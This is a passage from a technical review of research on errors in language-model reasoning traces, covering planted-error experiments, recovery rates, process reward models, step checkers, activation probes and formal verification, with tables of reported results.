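Real mistakes did less damage in LaBoR, a benchmark of 53 competition problems, each with a faulty first step written by a DeepSeek model. For most of the open-weight models tested, starting from the faulty step lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4 points compared with starting from scratch. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the strongest at 47.2%, was unaffected. A drop of 3.7 points amounts to about two of the 53 problems. The benchmark includes only first steps from which two smaller DeepSeek models failed to recover, so typical mistakes may do even less harm.

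### Planting errors

An error that a model makes on its own may just be a sign that it was going to get the problem wrong anyway. To test whether an error affects the answer, researchers can plant one in a trace and let the model continue.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered this opening, for example by moving a decimal point, swapping multiplication for division, or turning "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5". The original model continued as if it had written the altered text itself. The table shows how many problems each model solved with and without the change.

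| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, altered | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
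| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

The three smallest models rarely recovered on GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two reasoning models in the test, nearly always did. Llama and Qwen 2.5 had no special training in long reasoning but still recovered in over 40% of cases. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered text used 1.5. Llama calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the figure in the problem was 1.2 and redid the calculation.

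Most of the models kept a larger share of their accuracy on MATH-500 than on GSM8K, even though MATH-500 problems are harder. This may be because 100 tokens is a smaller part of a longer solution, which leaves the model more of the solution in which to find the error.

Recovery also depended on the style of the opening. QwQ's score on GSM8K fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when it had to continue an altered opening by another model. Silver and colleagues found that the opening's style affected whether QwQ began its usual self-checking.

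Models recovered much better in a larger experiment. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They cut each model's trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven changes at that point and let the model continue eight times. They counted a model as recovered if at least five of the eight attempts gave the right answer.

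The changes were:

- a wrong reasoning step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic
- random characters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a correct step written by another model
- a paraphrase of everything so far

Most models recovered almost every time. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Changes near the start did more harm than later ones. Even after five wrong steps separated by reasoning, the two strongest models stayed above 99%.

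Some of these planted errors may not have been errors. The researchers' example of a wrong step comes from a problem in which putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N gives a number that is 12 less than 9N. The supposedly wrong step states that the new number, 500 + N, is 12 less than 9N, which matches the problem. Another language model wrote these steps, and if it often failed to make a mistake, the recovery rates for this kind of change are too high. The example of an invented fact, however, is clearly false.

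The two experiments also planted errors differently. Silver and colleagues changed a line that the rest of the solution was likely to need. von Recum and colleagues added the wrong step or fact at the end of an otherwise intact trace, so the model could continue from the earlier steps without using it. Their models had also been trained on long reasoning and had already solved every problem in the test.

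The models used extra text to recover. For eight of the nine, a wrong step made the trace 9% to 32% longer, and an invented fact 11% to 66% longer. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about 390% more after either change. It also wrote about 400% more after a correct step written by another model, so the interruption itself seems to have caused most of the increase.

Models often reacted to a planted error with a remark such as "Wait, that's not quite right." About 15% of sentences in an undisturbed trace expressed doubt. This share jumped after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. This is consistent with models repairing an error soon or not at all, but it could also mean that most errors needed no further attention.

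The paraphrases give some evidence that doubt helps. They kept the content of the trace but removed much of the hesitation, and the models then expressed less doubt themselves. Accuracy fell more consistently after paraphrasing than after any of the planted errors. But adding "Wait" right after a wrong step or an invented fact raised recovery on the logic problems by only about 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. Most models were already close to perfect, which left little room for improvement.

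### Early errors against late ones

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report the reverse pattern in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*. They planted numerical and symbolic errors at different points in correct chains, had the model continue, and found that later errors were more likely to lead to a wrong answer. They suggest that an early error tends to trigger self-correction, while a model near the end has committed to its line of reasoning.

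They fitted a formula to their results in which an error does exponentially more damage the later it occurs in the chain, and used it to build ASCoT, a method that concentrates its checks on late steps. ASCoT's results only weakly support the formula. Without shortening the chains, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 86.2% to 86.9% on GSM8K and from 48.6% to 48.8% on MATH-500, where the gain amounts to one problem out of 500.

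Late errors may look so harmful simply because the last lines of a solution usually state the answer, so corrupting them can change the answer itself. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this by giving models complete solutions to GSM8K problems and asking for the answer. For Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the final third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia removed only the line that stated the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%.

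In another test, every step was correct but the last line gave a wrong answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters almost never got the right answer. Larger models followed the wrong line less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed it 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B about 1% of the time.

Garcia also wrote problems whose solutions set up the important quantities early and never restated the answer. Corrupting the first third of these solutions lowered accuracy by 77 points. The position that seems to matter most can therefore depend on how the researcher wrote the solutions.

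This criticism applies only partly to Zhang and colleagues. Garcia gave models finished solutions to read, whereas Zhang and colleagues had models continue from the error, so no unaltered answer line came after it. But the last step of a grade-school problem often produces the answer. If that step contains the planted error, the model has almost nothing left to do except copy the wrong number.

In a long trace, a stated answer can instead protect against a later error. Reasoning models often find the answer well before the end and spend the rest of the trace checking it. Liao and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model kept writing at length even when its first step was already enough for a correct answer. An error planted 90% of the way through such a trace comes after the model has written the right answer, while an error planted at 10% usually comes before. This could explain why von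 Recum and colleagues found early changes more harmful, although their experiment did not separate this explanation from others.

To predict whether an error will reach the answer, it is more useful to know whether the trace already contains the answer and how much reasoning follows the error than to know the error's position, which is a poor guide on its own.

### What makes an error harmful

Whether an early error reaches the answer depends on the kind of task, as well as on whether later steps use the error. When a model tracks shuffled cups, an uncorrected error makes the answer wrong, but in a multiple-choice question it may do no harm.

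False content can even improve accuracy. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIVE*, gave models a task together with a caption that automatic detectors had judged either faithful or hallucinated. On PlantVillage, a set of leaf photographs, GPT-4o got 62.7% right with faithful captions and 77.4% with hallucinated ones. Accuracy also rose on most of the other image tasks, though many of the gains were small. Results on text tasks were mixed. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 58.9% on a chemistry task but rose from 89.3% to 92.9% on a logic task.

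The captions came with the question, so this is only indirect evidence about errors in a model's own trace. The definition of a hallucination also includes guesses that the image cannot confirm, so a caption that names a plant disease might count as hallucinated but still be right, and therefore be a useful hint.

It also matters whether the model can check the claim. The overtime rate of 1.5 was easy to catch because the question gave the right figure. A false historical claim is harder to catch because a model without a search tool can compare it only with its own memory, which may be the source of the mistake.

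A stronger model is more likely to use these chances. In one test, von Recum and colleagues planted changes 30% of the way through a trace, then had either the same model or a different one continue it. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when the weakest model had written the opening, and in 99.3% when it had written the opening itself. The weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, recovered in only 67.1% of cases when continuing QwQ's traces, slightly more than the 65.3% when continuing its own.

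## How are wrong steps detected?

A detector takes a reasoning trace and gives each step a score or a verdict. Some detectors use only the text. Others compare the trace with more samples from the same model, examine the model's activations, or translate the steps into a formal language so that a program can check them. Many detectors are trained on labelled examples, and how researchers label them affects which errors a detector can find.

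### Process reward models

A process reward model takes a question and a solution and gives each step a score between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the step is good. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution.

To train a process reward model, developers need solutions with a label y for each step, 1 for good and 0 for bad. Training adjusts the model so that its scores r make this penalty small:

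−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

If a step has the label "bad", a score of 0.98 costs 3.91 and a score of 0.20 costs only 0.22.

The score for a whole trace is usually the minimum or the product of its step scores. If four steps score 0.99, 0.98, 0.20 and 0.97, the minimum is 0.20 and the product is 0.19. The two can differ widely in long traces. A hundred steps that each score 0.99 have a minimum of 0.99 but a product of 0.37, so the product penalises length. The minimum does not reflect how many steps are doubtful, so a trace with ten doubtful steps can score the same as a trace with one. Neither method accounts for whether later steps use the doubtful one, so a mistake that the model abandoned lowers the score as much as a mistake on which the whole argument depends.

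A process reward model tends to miss the kinds of error that had good labels in its training data. Human experts can label accurately, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes.

### Labels from continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) rated a step by how often a model could reach the right answer from it. They cut a solution after the step, had a language model write eight continuations, and compared each final answer with the reference answer. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained their process reward model on the hard labels, which were easier to use.

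Neither label measures whether the step is true. If a step is false but 7 of 8 continuations recover from it, its soft label is 0.875 and its hard label is 1. In the min() trace, every continuation that carries 26,047 forward and finishes the comparison correctly reaches −69, so the step with that wrong number could get a perfect label. The method cannot detect errors that leave the answer correct, because it defines a good step as one that leads to a correct answer.

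More continuations make the hard label worse at catching false steps. If each continuation from a false step has a 20% chance of success, at least one succeeds 59% of the time with four continuations and 83% of the time with eight. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps of grade-school problems by hand, and the hard labels from their best model agreed with these labels 86% of the time with four continuations. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attributed to false positives.

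A correct step can also be wrongly labeled 0 if the model that writes the continuations cannot solve the problem. The labels were noticeably worse when the researchers removed the relevant questions from that model's training data, so the labels partly measure the model's ability.

One of the paper's examples of success seems to include a wrong step that the process reward model failed to detect. A Hungarian exam question describes a sequence that starts at 18 and changes by a constant d from each term to the next. The first six terms have the same sum as the first seven, so the seventh term is 0 and d = −3. One solution correctly found d and the 13th term, −18. But its second step, as printed in the paper, gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d instead of 108 + 15d. The process reward model scored this step 0.85.

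The paper leaves out the next few steps, but if the solution carried the mistake into the sum of seven terms, it would cancel, because only the difference between the sums matters. A second solution gave the sum as 90 + 15d, and that error made the answer wrong. The process reward model scored that step 0.53, much lower than the step whose error didn't change the answer.

The paper's main results measure only final answers, so they could not reveal this problem. A 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 256 solutions to each problem in a sample from MATH. The most common answer was right 45.4% of the time, and the answer from the solution with the best process score was right 47.0% of the time. A false step hardly matters for choosing an answer if the model can recover from it.

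Another approach compares each step with a written reference solution. In the same study, this matched human labels at most 76% of the time, compared with 85% for continuations. It could catch 108 + 30d if the reference solution gives the sum, but it can also reject correct steps from a solution that uses a different method.

### Checkers that read the text

A checker is a language model asked to find errors in another model's trace. In the simplest procedure, it receives the question and all the steps so far and evaluates the latest one. This requires no special training, but checkers tend to accept what they read, and irrelevant text can distract them.

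Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, instead showed the checker only a step's premises. They define these as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify the step. Their method, PARC, works as follows:

1. A language model lists the premises of each step.
2. The checker looks at the step alone for mathematical mistakes, then judges whether it follows from its premises.
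3. A program follows the links between steps and flags any sound step that has a faulty premise.

The researchers call the third kind of fault an accumulation error. In the min() trace, step four is itself a mistake, and step five is an accumulation error because it makes a correct comparison using a wrong number.

Missing a premise does more harm than listing an extra one, because the checker can't verify a step without all its premises. Llama 3.1 70B found over 96% of premises on each of four sets of mathematics problems when it listed all of a step's premises at once. Asking the model about every pair of steps separately takes 190 questions for a 20-step solution, and was less accurate overall in the researchers' tests on GSM8K because the model often included steps that mattered only indirectly.

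Llama 3.1 8B generated the solutions in these tests, and OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers reviewed 71 samples and found problems with five of the error labels. The table shows how often each checker classified a step correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

| Checker | What it saw | Correct steps | New errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
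| Llama 3.1 70B | All earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The large improvement on accumulation errors is partly due to the procedure. A checker given all the earlier steps has to identify an inherited fault by itself, whereas in PARC a program derives it from the links between steps. The smaller gains on new errors are better evidence that a narrow context improves the checker's judgement. The narrow context also led to more false alarms, including in solutions with correct answers.

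Tests that use planted errors may overstate how well models detect wrong steps. In the same experiments, GPT-4o could see all the earlier steps and classified 75% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions where the researchers had planted an error, but only 54% in solutions where the model had made the error itself.

Checking a step against its premises works well for proof by contradiction. In the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the false assumption is a premise, and the checker only has to decide whether the next line follows from it. But the checker cannot detect that a step contradicts an earlier one that isn't listed among the step's premises. It can also pass a proof that leaves out a whole case, since every step in the proof may follow from the ones before it.

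Finding the links between steps takes a lot of computation when a reasoning model's trace is long. Lee and colleagues used large language models for this. *LCoT-GV* (2026) instead uses natural language inference models, which classify whether one text supports or contradicts another. It also describes an earlier method, Graph-of-Verification, which stops checking a branch of the argument at its first error. This saves computation but leaves the later steps in that branch unchecked, and one of them may correct the error.

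### Asking the model again

A consistency test needs no outside source of truth. Suppose a trace gives 1731 as the date of the Treaty of Utrecht. A tester then asks the same model a separate question, "When did the parties sign the Treaty of Utrecht?" If the model's answer is 1713, which is correct, the disagreement is a reason to check the step.

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* measured how often a model that gets a fact wrong while reasoning can answer correctly when asked about that fact separately. Two versions of Qwen3-4B worked on 2,500 problems. When the final answer was wrong, a much larger Qwen model located the faulty step and, if the error was factual, rewrote the claim as a separate question. The smaller models answered that question correctly in nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases.

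This figure doesn't show how well the test would work as a detector. The larger model had already found the error, whereas a real detector would have to test every claim in the trace with a separate question. It would wrongly flag some true claims because the model would answer those questions incorrectly. The analysis also left out every trace with a correct answer.

The test misses errors that the model makes both times, such as a date it learned incorrectly. It is also hard to apply to a step like "so x = 17", which has no meaning without the steps before it.

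Another form of the test compares a step with other traces that the model writes for the same problem. In the same paper, the model labels each of the other traces +1 if it supports the step, −1 if it contradicts the step and 0 if it does neither. The step's score is the weighted sum of these labels, with more weight for traces that have correct answers. For example, if correct-answer traces have a weight of 1 and wrong-answer traces have a weight of 0.5, a step that two correct-answer traces support and one wrong-answer trace contradicts would score 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The researchers use these scores as rewards in training.

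This score could flag the error in the min() trace, which a label from continuations could not. Most other traces would presumably give 25,913 as the fourth step, which contradicts 26,047 even though the final answers agree. But a mistake the model makes in most attempts would score well, and a correct step from an unusual solution may get no support from the other traces.

### How reasoning hides the signs of an error

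Many older detectors look for signs of uncertainty, such as a low probability for the words the model chose, but written reasoning can weaken these signs. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this on open-weight models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They looked at wrong final answers, not wrong steps.

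AUROC measures detection as the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On a set of science questions, chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 90.5% to 97.7%, but the AUROC of a detector based on the probability of the chosen option fell from 0.86 to 0.77. The model had become more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

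Cheng and colleagues then compared eight detectors across different models, datasets and prompts. AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons, or 57%. Random variation alone would produce a fall in about half of them, so this count is weaker evidence than it may seem. The set of wrong answers also changed, since reasoning probably corrected the easiest mistakes, and the ones that remained may have been harder to detect anyway.

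Detectors that ask the model how sure it is were the worst affected. In one case, the model gave a wrong answer about Walter Matthau's first film and wrote that it was relying on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Detectors that compare several samples were less affected. For the Matthau question, a few samples still gave the right film, *The Kentuckian*, so comparing them revealed a disagreement.

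### Probes on a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It can flag a wrong step as soon as the model has written it, with almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the activations, which companies do not normally provide for their commercial models.

For their streaming detector, Lu and colleagues trained probes on three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The input is a weighted average of the activations for all the tokens in a step. The last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first, because it comes after the model has processed the rest of the step. One probe was trained on Claude's step-level labels to estimate whether the step contains a hallucination. A second uses the same average and the first probe's output to estimate the prefix-level state.

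The step probe's AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.93, but it was much less useful early in a trace. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes of this kind detected only about a third of the hallucinated steps in the first third of the trace, compared with over 80% in the last third.

The training data are also a problem for detecting errors behind correct answers. Lu and colleagues discarded traces that recovered from a long hallucinated stretch without a valid correction, which removed some of the cases where flawed reasoning leads to a correct answer.

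### When a prediction settles

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, used a signal that needs no labels to calculate. They take the activations from several late layers and convert each into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had stopped at that layer. They then measure how much these probabilities differ from the final layer's:

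reasoning score = average of JSD(final layer's probabilities, late layer's probabilities)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The score is the average JSD over every token in the step and every chosen layer. It is close to zero if the late layers give nearly the same probabilities as the final layer, and higher if they give 15 the highest probability but the final layer gives it to 12.

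Sun and colleagues interpret a low score as shallow pattern matching and a higher one as deeper reasoning. To test this, they added irrelevant remarks to grade-school problems and had GPT-4o mark the steps where the remarks had misled the model being tested. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's traces that ended in correct answers, the marked steps had lower scores on average. This is one of the few studies to test an internal signal on flawed steps behind correct answers.

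Very high scores also accompanied mistakes, often where the model changed a correct step to a wrong one, so the score is not a simple measure of error. Hallucinated traces tended to have scores that varied more in the early steps. Later steps in these traces also attended more to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores. Sun and colleagues built their detector on these patterns.

A low score could also come from an easy step, since a model can settle early on 2 + 2 = 4. The score is an average over all the tokens, so one wrong digit in a long sentence may barely change it.

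### Tracing the computation behind a step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, examined how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced a step. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), has four stages.

One method first replaces part of each layer of the model with a transcoder, which produces roughly the same output using a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and some correspond to a recognisable idea, such as multiplication. For each step, the method then draws an attribution graph, in which weighted arrows show how much each input token and active feature contributed to the model's output. It summarises the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely the arrows connect them. A classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

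For logic and arithmetic expressions, a program could check every step, so the labels are exact. For GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B labelled the steps, and people reviewed a substantial share. The labels don't depend on whether the final answer is right, so a false step can still count as false in a trace with a correct answer. The last column of the table shows how many correct steps the classifier flags when set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

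| Task | CRV's AUROC | Best rival's AUROC | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

CRV outperformed every other method tested, but on GSM8K, at the setting where it catches nearly all wrong steps, it would flag too many correct steps to be of much practical use. If 50 of 1,000 steps were wrong, it would flag about 48 of them along with 756 correct ones.

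CRV also needs to be trained on each kind of task. A classifier trained on arithmetic expressions scored only 0.57 on GSM8K, although one trained on all three tasks did about as well as one trained only on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues say that CRV takes too much computation for routine checking and intend it as a tool for studying errors.

One of their case studies suggests that the signal is related to the cause of an error. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied the result by 7 too early, getting 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the researchers traced it to a single highly active feature. When they switched the feature off, the model added the 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected a second error by strengthening a feature, but two cases don't show how often this works.

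The study also tested simple probes on the same steps, which reached an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56. Lu and colleagues' probes did far better, but on a different task. Between 14% and 39% of the steps in that task were labelled as hallucinations, and the labels depended partly on whether the final answer was wrong. A probe could therefore do well partly by recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong, which would help much less in finding a single false step in an otherwise sound solution.

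*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses attribution graphs to look for traces that do not reflect the model's computation. Because this tests faithfulness, not correctness, such a detector should not flag a trace that faithfully records a mistake.

### Translating steps into logic

The strictest check is to write a step in a formal language and have a program verify it. Lean, for example, is a language for mathematical statements and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every inference follows the rules.

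To check a step with Lean, a person or a language model first translates the step and its premises into a formal statement. A person or program then looks for a proof, and Lean checks it. In the min() trace, the fourth step would become 4 × 6475 − 67 − (−80) = 26,047, which has no proof. Lean would also catch some gaps that readers overlook, such as the unchecked divisions by x that Mang and colleagues describe.

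The weak point of formal verification is translating the original sentences into formal statements, which Mukherjee and colleagues describe as challenging. They also note that formal methods often assume the solution is already known. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original sentence.

Small choices in translating a step into formal language can change its meaning. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. If a translator treats the quantities in a problem as natural numbers, a false step about a debt or a temperature could pass. A true step could also fail, because (3 − 5) + 5 comes out as 5 instead of 3. Ordinary language can also be ambiguous. "Every student solved a problem" may mean that each student solved some problem or that they all solved the same one, and a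 proof may work for only one of these readings.

A language model translating a step into Lean may also correct it without being asked. If it writes 25,913 in place of 26,047, Lean will accept a statement that isn't in the trace. The translation may also contain contradictory premises. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of a false step.

If the search for a proof fails, the step may still be true, because the proof may be too hard to find. Showing that the step is false requires proving its negation or giving a counterexample.

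A proof of the final answer doesn't verify the original reasoning either. Someone could prove that the minimum in the puzzle is −69 without using the fourth step. The translation can be used to check the trace only if it keeps each step and the links between them.

Some traces need no translation because a program can already read them. This let Valmeekam and colleagues check every line of their maze traces, and Gull and colleagues recompute the printed arithmetic in engineering solutions. Most reasoning also depends on claims about the world. In the violin question, Lean could prove that a formula gives a lower frequency when the mass increases, but not that the formula describes a violin with a mute on its bridge.

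## Do checkers catch errors behind correct answers?

Checkers catch some of these errors, but less reliably than errors that lead to a wrong answer. In one direct test, the average checker flagged about half of the solutions that had a correct answer and a wrong step. It also flagged about a third of the solutions with no error.

### Eight checkers, with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues gave their 237 physics solutions to eight language models, ranging from the open-weight Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5. Each checker had to decide whether a solution contained an error and, if so, name the first false step.

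In the blind condition, the checker saw only the question and the solution. In the certified condition, it also saw the reference answer. The prompt described this answer as known to be correct, but warned that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

The researchers scored detection by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a checker flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. A checker that flags everything catches every flawed solution but passes no sound ones, so it scores 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Flash came close to this in the blind condition, flagging 97% of flawed solutions but passing only 8% of sound ones, for a score of 0.525. Fable 5 had the best blind score, 0.844.

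The table gives averages for the eight checkers. The last two rows are approximate because they come from combining other averages in the paper.

| | Blind | With certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Flawed solutions flagged | 61.9% | 83.6% |
| Sound solutions passed | 65.5% | 75.7% |
| First false step named exactly | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Flawed solutions with wrong answers flagged | 65% | 95% |
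| Flawed solutions with correct answers flagged | 52% | 44% |

### A rule that ignores the reasoning

The rise in balanced accuracy looks like better checking, but a very simple rule scores even higher. Suppose a program flags a solution only if its final answer differs from the reference answer. Of the 107 flawed solutions, 83 have a wrong answer, so the program catches those. It also passes all 130 sound solutions. Its balanced accuracy is

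½ (83/107 + 130/130) = 0.888

The program does better than the average checker given the same answer, and better than Fable 5 without the answer. But it misses all 24 errors behind correct answers and cannot locate any error.

The rule does well because most flawed solutions in this dataset end in a wrong answer. It would score 0.98 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, where only 7 of 207 flawed solutions have a correct answer, but 0.83 on the Omni-MATH part, where 259 of 759 do.

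### Where the improvement came from

Recall is the share of flawed solutions that a checker flags. On solutions with wrong answers, showing checkers the certified answer raised their average recall by 0.299. Qwen3-32B reached 0.962, close to Fable 5's 0.988, although their blind balanced accuracies differ by more than 0.3. A weak checker can flag these solutions because it only has to notice that the solution's answer differs from the certified one.

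On the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, recall changed by −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030). This gives no evidence of improvement, but it does not establish a decline either, because the interval includes zero. The difference between the two groups is clearer. The change in recall was 0.382 higher for wrong answers than for correct ones (interval 0.256 to 0.506), and the difference was positive for all eight checkers.

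On solutions with correct answers, the checkers' average balanced accuracy was 0.586 when they worked blind and 0.597 when they were given the certified answer, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At the average blind rates, a checker would flag about 12 of the 24 flawed solutions and 45 of the 130 sound ones. Only about 22% of those flags would be right, compared with 16% if flags were placed at random.

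The average includes some weak checkers, but strong ones also missed many flawed solutions. Fable 5's published rates imply that it flagged at most about half of the flawed solutions with correct answers when working blind. It flagged about 83% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers.

Many of the 24 errors did little harm to the argument, but two were in steps it depended on. Blind checkers flagged these two errors 88% of the time, while checkers who had the certified answer flagged them 56% of the time. Two solutions are too few to support a conclusion, and Yeadon and colleagues do not draw one.

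In another condition, the researchers showed each checker its own blind verdict and the certified answer, then let it revise the verdict. The checkers then flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had initially passed, but only 18.0% of the flawed correct-answer solutions they had initially passed. They also withdrew some correct flags. The withdrawal rate was higher than in a control where they reconsidered without seeing the answer, by 41 percentage points for sound solutions and 19 points for flawed solutions with correct answers.

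Checkers also lean on a supplied answer when it is false.

Showing the checkers one step at a time did not help, partly because false alarms add up. Average balanced accuracy was 0.614, slightly below the blind score for whole solutions, and checkers identified the exact step in only 19.6% of flawed solutions. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps will flag about 40% of sound ten-step solutions (1 − 0.95¹⁰). This condition also hid the later steps, so it doesn't isolate the cause.

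### Naming the wrong step

The certified answer helped checkers detect that an error existed much more than it helped them locate it. The share of flawed solutions in which checkers flagged no step fell from 38.3% to 16.5%, but the share in which they flagged a step after the true first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. Checkers may have worked backwards from the wrong answer and stopped at a later mistake, although the experiment does not establish this.

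When a checker named a step in a flawed solution, it chose the right one about 42% of the time without the answer and 45% with it. For comparison, the physicists' labels and the AI labels matched in only 51.4% of cases where both named a step. On the 19 solutions where both sets of labels and the final label agreed, checkers named the right step 38.2% of the time without the answer and 63.2% with it. The answer seems to help checkers find errors that are easy to locate.

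Disagreement about steps is common elsewhere. The experts who labelled ProcessBench for Zheng and colleagues agreed less often on flawed solutions than on sound ones, even for grade-school problems. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, the automatic checker agreed with human labels less often on the process than on the outcome in all three settings tested. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checking, cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large collection of human-labelled mathematical steps.

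The labels for the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers are especially uncertain, since the lead author settled 16 of them. If a checker found a subtle error that the labellers had missed, that would count as a false alarm. The researchers also accidentally consulted Fable 5 on about three disputed solutions before testing it as a checker, although leaving it out does not change the central results.

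### ProcessBench, split by final answer

ProcessBench tests whether a detector can identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on error-free ones, so it is low if either accuracy is low. A program that only compares final answers would score zero because it cannot identify which step is wrong.

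Most reported scores combine flawed solutions that reach correct answers with those that reach wrong ones. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) separately reports accuracy on the 521 flawed solutions with correct answers. Accuracy on those with wrong answers can then be calculated from the overall figures and the number of solutions of each kind, assuming that both reported figures require the checker to identify the exact step containing the error.

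The table compares four process reward models, all built from Qwen2.5-Math models. They scored the steps without seeing the reference answer.

| Training labels | Parameters | MATH, correct answer | MATH, wrong answer | Omni-MATH, correct answer | Omni-MATH, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 7 billion | 9.6% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Human experts | 7 billion | 50.0% | 47.6% | 28.2% | 30.6% |
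| Continuations and a checker, where they agree | 7 billion | 68.1% | 68.0% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| Continuations and a checker, where they agree | 72 billion | 76.6% | 73.8% | 64.5% | 65.0% |

The model trained on labels from continuations found few errors of either kind and did relatively worse on those behind correct answers, as one would expect from labels that depend only on final answers. The other three models showed almost no gap on these two benchmarks, but on OlympiadBench the two models trained on combined labels were 7 to 10 percentage points less accurate when the answer was correct.

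To produce the combined labels, the researchers kept a solution only if the continuations and a language model placed the error at the same step. If a false step usually leads to the right answer, the continuations label it correct but a good checker flags it, so this filter discards the solution. The process reward model is then trained on fewer examples that teach it to accept such steps.

These results are more encouraging than those from the physics solutions, but false alarms remain a problem. The 72-billion-parameter model wrongly flagged 12% of sound solutions on MATH and 21% on Omni-MATH. The nine other open models in the comparison, including those in the first two rows, did much worse on errors behind correct answers, averaging between 4% and 38% across the four benchmarks.

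In early 2025, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* tested three general-purpose models on this task, GPT-4o and two open-weight models, and found that none did it well either. The annotators could ignore minor slips that didn't affect the answer, so harmless errors probably don't explain the whole failure.

### Newer checkers and harder solutions

Reasoning models now do well on ProcessBench. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *OPV* that the benchmark has become too easy because its solutions come from models without reasoning training, which make more elementary mistakes. They built OPV-Bench, a set of 2,200 expert-labeled solutions, and trained a 32-billion-parameter checker called OPV.

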